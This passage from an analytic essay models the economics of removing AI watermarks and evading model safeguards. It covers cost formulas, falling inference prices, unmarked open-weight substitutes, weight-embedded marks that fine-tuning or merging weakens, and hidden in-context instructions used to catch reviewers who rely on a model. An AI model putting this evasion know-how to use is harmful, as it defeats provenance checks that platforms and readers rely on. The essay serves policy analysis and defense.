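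Good evidence supports part of this reply. Tests show that defeating the best safeguards now takes skilled people hours and often many attempts. OpenAI says it has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as high-risk, so companies can act on suspicion before they are sure. But there is much less evidence on how often companies catch real attackers in time. Invited testers don't need to hide, whereas a careful attacker can work slowly, spread the attempts over several accounts or practise on another company's model, and that company may have no reason to warn its competitor.

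The UK AI Security Institute argues more broadly that strong safeguards on the leading models can delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. It accepts that safeguards won't prevent all misuse, partly because building a model with any given ability keeps getting cheaper. Governments and companies can use the delay, which the Institute calls an "adaptation buffer", to strengthen other defences. This is plausible for hacking, where the same models can help find and repair weaknesses in software. The benefit depends on whether defenders do the work in time, which expert hours don't measure.

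For an open-weight model, the interval has to come before release. Once people have downloaded the model, the developer can't close their accounts, repair their copies or see their attempts to remove its safeguards. An attacker can keep trying for as long as it takes, so the developer has to judge before release how much harm the model could do without its safeguards.

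## How cheaper and open models change the cost of evasion

Evaders can benefit from progress in AI just by waiting. A cheaper model lowers the per-item cost of rewriting an article, *c* in the evader's formula, and a better model destroys less of the article's value, *q*. Coding models also help people write removal tools, which lowers the fixed cost, *F*. But an evader may also have to pay for accounts or risk a fine or a reputation, and none of these depends directly on the price of a model.

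### Costs that fall and costs that may not

The price of a phone verification depends on how hard it is to get a number in a particular country, and the size of a fine depends on lawmakers and courts. The risk of later detection can even grow, because a platform can test a stored picture again next year with a better detector, and the evader can't take back copies that other people have saved.

Some of these costs do fall indirectly. Software already solves many CAPTCHAs that people used to solve for a fee, and a model that posts and replies like a person may keep a fake account open for longer. Checking rewritten text also gets cheaper. Paying someone to read a rewritten 1,000-word article costs 36 cents, while a model priced at $5 per million tokens can read it for 0.65 cents. The model may, however, miss mistakes that would put readers off.

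Suppose removal eventually becomes free and flawless, so that *c*, *F* and *q* are all zero. Evasion then pays as long as the chance of getting caught, *d*, satisfies

*d* < (*v* − *a*)/(*v* + *L*),

where *v* is the value of an item that passes, *a* the value of the best alternative and *L* the additional loss from getting caught. The table compares this limit with the one for the $50 tool in the earlier examples, which costs one cent per item to run and destroys a tenth of the item's value.

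| Evader | Assumed *d* | Limit on *d* with the $50 tool | Limit on *d* with free, flawless removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 5% | 2.5% | 8.3% |
| Content farm | 20% | 11% | 40% |
| Travel contributor | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Propaganda office | 20% | 37% | 44% |

At the assumed detection rates, the $50 tool does not make evasion profitable for the student or the content farm, but free removal would. Even then, a university could deter the student by catching one cheat in ten, and a website could deter the farm by catching half of its articles. The propaganda office's limit hardly changes, because removal was never a large part of its costs.

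But *d* will probably change as removal improves. A flawless remover leaves no watermark or forensic trace, so the website would have to catch evaders by other means, such as readers' complaints or unusual account activity.

### How fast the price of a given ability falls

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, or standard tests, covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. It estimates that this price fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In early 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a hard science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Paraphrases by the same model defeated all the text watermarks that *VOW* compared.

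An earlier estimate, in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), was a 5- to 10-fold fall each year. Economists who average over many models, instead of following the cheapest, find slower declines. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates that the price of a given quality falls by 71% a year, while *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) puts the fall at about 40%. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models.

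These rates show how long an evader would have to wait. If a cost starts at *C* and halves every *h* months, it is *C* × 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup> after *t* months, and it reaches a threshold *T* after

*t* = *h* log<sub>2</sub>(*C*/*T*).

Suppose thorough removal costs $4 an item and an evader can afford 25 cents. The cost has to halve four times, which takes 24 months if the halving time *h* is six months.

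| Estimate | Halving time | Time from $4 to 25 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, average | 3.2 months | 13 months |
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | 3.6–5.2 months | 14–21 months |
| Zhang and colleagues | 6.7 months | 27 months |
| Du, economy models | 13 months | 53 months |
| Zhu | 16 months | 65 months |

An evader wants the cheapest model that can do a fixed job, so Roodman and Bye's method fits best. But their benchmarks test mathematics and chess, and nobody has measured how fast the price falls for a paraphrase that removes a watermark and that people will still read. Zhu's margin of error is also wide, with possible halving times ranging from nine months to more than six years.

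The formula also assumes the whole cost falls. If 10 cents of the $4 pays for accounts that don't get cheaper, the other $3.90 has to fall to 15 cents, which takes 28 months instead of 24. If accounts cost 25 cents per item, the total always stays above 25 cents.

### Why a steady halving is an assumption

Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given ability falls by 66% a quarter at first, but by only 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competition brings the price down. Models have been able to paraphrase text for years, so the slower rate, which halves the price every 5.4 months, may better predict the price of rewriting. If the first halving takes six months and each later one takes 50% longer than the one before, the fall from $4 to 25 cents takes 49 months.

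Prices also fall in steps. Companies rarely cut the price of an existing model, and Zhang and colleagues found that a model's list price changed in only 3.5% of the weeks they observed. The price of a given quality falls when a new model offers more for the same money. In Zhu's data, half of the fall over 18 months came in two months of 2025, and prices did not fall at all from January to July 2026. An evader might therefore see no change in cost for half a year and then see it halve within weeks.

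Cheaper tokens don't necessarily make a completed task cheaper, because newer models may use more of them. Zhu could not establish that the quality-adjusted price of a completed task had fallen, although the data covered few of the cheapest models and relied on token counts measured once, in the summer of 2026. Epoch AI warns that very capable models may need a minimum size, and that small models trained to imitate larger ones do better on benchmarks than in general use.

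Today's prices may also be artificially low. Nils Lehr pointed out in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article that investors are covering AI companies' losses. If that support ended, hosted models could become more expensive. Evaders who use open-weight models are partly protected from such price increases. *The Price of Progress* (2025) argues that declines in these models' running costs are more likely to reflect technical improvements, which remain available after a company changes its prices.

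All these estimates are for language models, and Zhu excludes image generation. The cost of running a particular image remover depends mainly on the price of computing. Roodman and Bye say that AI has become cheaper six times faster than computing has, which implies that the price of computing halves about every 19 months. At that rate, UnMarker's 12.5 cents per picture would take seven years to fall to the 0.6 cents that a content farm could afford for a five-cent picture. A more efficient remover could reach that price much sooner, so new tools probably matter more for images than cheaper processors do.

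### The limit set by unmarked substitutes

An evader may be able to use an unmarked model instead of removing a watermark. Suppose a marked model's output is worth $10 to an evader once the watermark is removed, and the best unmarked model's output is worth $9. If removal costs 60 cents, the evader removes the watermark and keeps $9.40. If removal costs $3, the evader switches to the unmarked model and keeps $9. The watermark therefore can't cost this evader more than $1, however hard it is to remove.

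Switching may have a cost of its own, such as the work of setting up another model. If this comes to 50 cents per item, the substitute is worth only $8.50 and the limit rises to $1.50. In general, the most that a mark can cost an evader is

*V*<sub>marked</sub> − *V*<sub>unmarked</sub> + *s*,

where the two *V*s are the values of the clean outputs, each after the price of the model, and *s* is the cost of switching. Stronger watermarks don't raise this limit. It rises if marked models improve faster than unmarked ones and falls if the unmarked ones catch up.

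Open-weight models have come close to the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the score of each leading open-weight model. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights came out a month earlier, and a model's gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model replaces it.

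Other measures give a larger gap. Epoch AI estimates that it has averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Open-weight models may therefore be further behind in practice than their public scores suggest.

How much a few months matter depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues found that in a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models, a leading model's share of revenue typically halved within twelve weeks of its launch period as newer models arrived. Its share of use halved in nine weeks for programming and seven months for role-play, but didn't fall at all for translation. Habit may explain part of this, but people using models for translation seem to have had little reason to move to the newest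 one.

The same is probably true of travel articles and most propaganda posts. If last summer's best model already wrote them well enough, an unmarked substitute three months behind is almost as useful as the marked original, and even a perfect watermark would barely hinder the evader. Difficult programming is different because a few months of progress can matter a great deal, but code that has to be exact leaves little room for a watermark.

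The substitute isn't necessarily more expensive either. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Generating a new 1,000-word article therefore costs about 1.3 cents, the same as the earlier estimate for rewriting a marked one. A company that hosts an open-weight model can watermark its output, but an evader can look for a host that doesn't or run the model on rented machines.

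### Marks built into open-weight models

Developers could make evasion harder by building the watermark into open-weight models. *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026) says that watermarks added by separate software provide little or no security in open image models, because anyone who downloads the model can trivially switch them off. The paper describes a way to train the generator itself to produce marked pictures, which also avoids the delay of a separate marking step.

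A mark in the weights has to survive the ordinary changes people make to downloaded models. They fine-tune models for particular jobs, merge several into one, and quantize them (store the parameters less precisely to save memory). *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) tested the existing text watermarks of this kind and found that they weren't durable against such changes.

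Later designs survive fine-tuning better. *OpenStamp* (2026) reports that fine-tuning weakened every watermark it tested on Llama 2 7B, but that its own remained the easiest to detect. The longest fine-tuning run used about 60 million tokens, which would cost roughly $10 at the computing prices Maiwald and colleagues assumed. One person can pay this and share the altered model, so the cost per evader may be negligible.

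Merging a watermarked model with another model can remove the watermark even when nobody intends to. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) introduces the first text watermark designed to survive merging, and tests it on repeated merges with several fine-tuned models. Earlier researchers had merged a watermarked model only with its own unwatermarked original.

Stronger marks also reduce text quality. *OpenMarkX* (2025) trained models to imitate a watermark at two strengths. Doubling the strength raised the chance that a marked text would score above an unmarked one from 84% to 99%, but it also raised perplexity, a language-model measure of how unnatural text is, from 4.1 to 5.0. A developer competing for downloads may not accept the lower quality, and users who dislike the mark can choose another open-weight model.

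Nobody has yet shown that a watermark survives when users modify a leading open-weight model. A fragile watermark could still identify people who use a model without modifying it. In *Watermarking considered overrated?*, a 2023 forum discussion, one participant guessed that many spammers are too unsophisticated to remove a watermark, even if spam filters looked for it. Spammers might not need the skill to remove one if someone packaged unwatermarked models into easy-to-use apps.

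Some watermarks also spread from one model to another. *BitMark* (2025) describes an image watermark that reappears in the output of other models trained on marked pictures. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that text watermarks can persist when someone trains a new model on another model's answers without permission. An open-weight model built this way might mark its output without its developer's knowledge. The original company's detector would identify the text as machine-written but might attribute it to the wrong model.

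### Why a provider may not want to mark

Unmarked substitutes also attract honest customers who don't want a label on their work. Liu and colleagues argue that a provider that watermarks its text loses these customers, while the public gets most of the benefit. The Batch's *Watermarking is a No-Go*, an early statement of the argument, gives the example of marketers who want their pages to rank highly in search results. If search engines demote machine-written text, these marketers will prefer a model that doesn't mark it.

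Suppose a provider has ten million subscribers who each pay $20 a month. If it marks its text and an equally good rival doesn't, perhaps 5% of them leave, and the provider loses $120 million a year in revenue. If all the major providers have to mark their text, the best unmarked alternative is an open-weight model some months behind, so perhaps only 1% leave and the loss falls to $24 million a year.

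A rule that binds every major provider also makes the watermark more effective against evaders. Suppose one provider's output, without a watermark, is worth $10 to an evader. If only that provider marks its output, the evader might switch to a rival's unmarked output worth $9.90, so the watermark can cost the evader at most 10 cents. If the other major providers also mark theirs and the best unmarked substitute is worth $9, the watermark can cost the evader up to $1.

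Article 50 of the EU's AI Act reduces what a provider loses by watermarking, because competitors that want to do business in Europe must comply too. OpenAI announced its new text watermark only once the law applied to its competitors. The Batch expected providers in other countries to ignore such laws, and Liu and colleagues add that regulation is hard to apply to models running on people's own computers. Evaders can still use models outside the law's reach, so the best of those models limits the quality they can get without a watermark.

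Liu and colleagues therefore look for uses that benefit the company or person applying the watermark. For example, a provider can use its watermark to filter its own models' output from the training data for its next model, since training on too much of that output can make a model worse. The provider can do this without a public detector and without customers noticing any difference.

They also recommend in-context watermarks, which are instructions hidden in a document that make a language model write in a detectable way. A conference organizer might add one to a paper sent out for review, to catch dishonest reviewers who have a model write their reports. Because the mark comes from the document, this works even with models that don't watermark their output, as long as they follow the instruction. It depends on the reviewer not noticing the instruction, and it doesn't work when the evader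 supplies the whole prompt.

Apple's experience with music suggests that customers will accept a mark in a product they like. Liu and colleagues recount how the iTunes store began removing copy protection from songs in 2007 but kept a tag in each file identifying the buyer. People kept buying because the songs were cheap and easy to get. An AI provider whose model is clearly better than any unmarked one can similarly mark its output and keep its customers, but this becomes harder as open-weight models catch up.

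### Cheaper detection

Cheaper computing also lowers defenders' costs. Goedecke considers detecting Claude's writing without a watermark by running every Anthropic model on a text and measuring how well each predicts the words. At $5 per million tokens, checking a 1,000-word article against the 19 models that Anthropic listed in December 2026 would cost about 12 cents, or $124,000 a day for a million articles. If prices halved every six months, the daily bill would fall below $2,000 in three years. But this method would also flag people who happen to write like Claude, as Goedecke points out, and cheaper computing doesn't solve that.

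Cheaper computing could matter more to platforms that now read only a picture's metadata. In the earlier example, a pixel-level check of 100 million pictures a day cost $10,000. Suppose evaders spent $12,500 to put 100,000 of those pictures through a remover, at 12.5 cents each. If the price of computing halves, both costs halve. The platform can then afford checks it used to skip, and removal becomes worthwhile for some people who couldn't afford it before. Which change matters more depends on how many people could almost afford removal before the price fell and whether the platform spends its savings on detection.

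Coding models can also help a provider build and test a new watermark faster, but they help evaders adapt their removal tools to it too. If evaders can catch up in a day, the provider would have to change the watermark every day or two to leave them without a working tool much of the time, and false matches would increase as old keys accumulated.

For text, better and cheaper models seem to help evaders more than defenders. Evaders get better paraphrases for less money, while defenders save little because testing for a watermark like SynthID-Text already costs almost nothing. More advanced models also tend to have fewer plausible choices for each word, which leaves less room to hide a watermark. Cheaper computing may help defenders more with methods that need more of it, such as watermarks tied to a passage's meaning.

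The evidence on images is more mixed. *One Prompt Is Enough* (2026) found that publicly available, general-purpose image-editing models can disrupt hidden watermarks while returning a usable picture. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 damaged the picture less than the older GPT Image 1 and still disrupted much of the watermark, so the quality loss from evasion is falling. The tests covered only 100 images and three watermarks, and did not include watermarks that a generator adds while making the picture.

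These editors are not ideal for someone who wants to pass off a fake as a photograph, though, because OpenAI and Google mark their own images. The edited picture should come back with a new AI watermark in place of the old one. An evader needs an editor of similar quality that doesn't watermark its output.

Tools that remove watermarks from images also tend to leave traces, and cheaper computing lets defenders retrain their forensic detectors more often as those tools change. For now, this can make evasion riskier at little expense to defenders, but the advantage should shrink as open-weight image models get better at producing natural fine detail.
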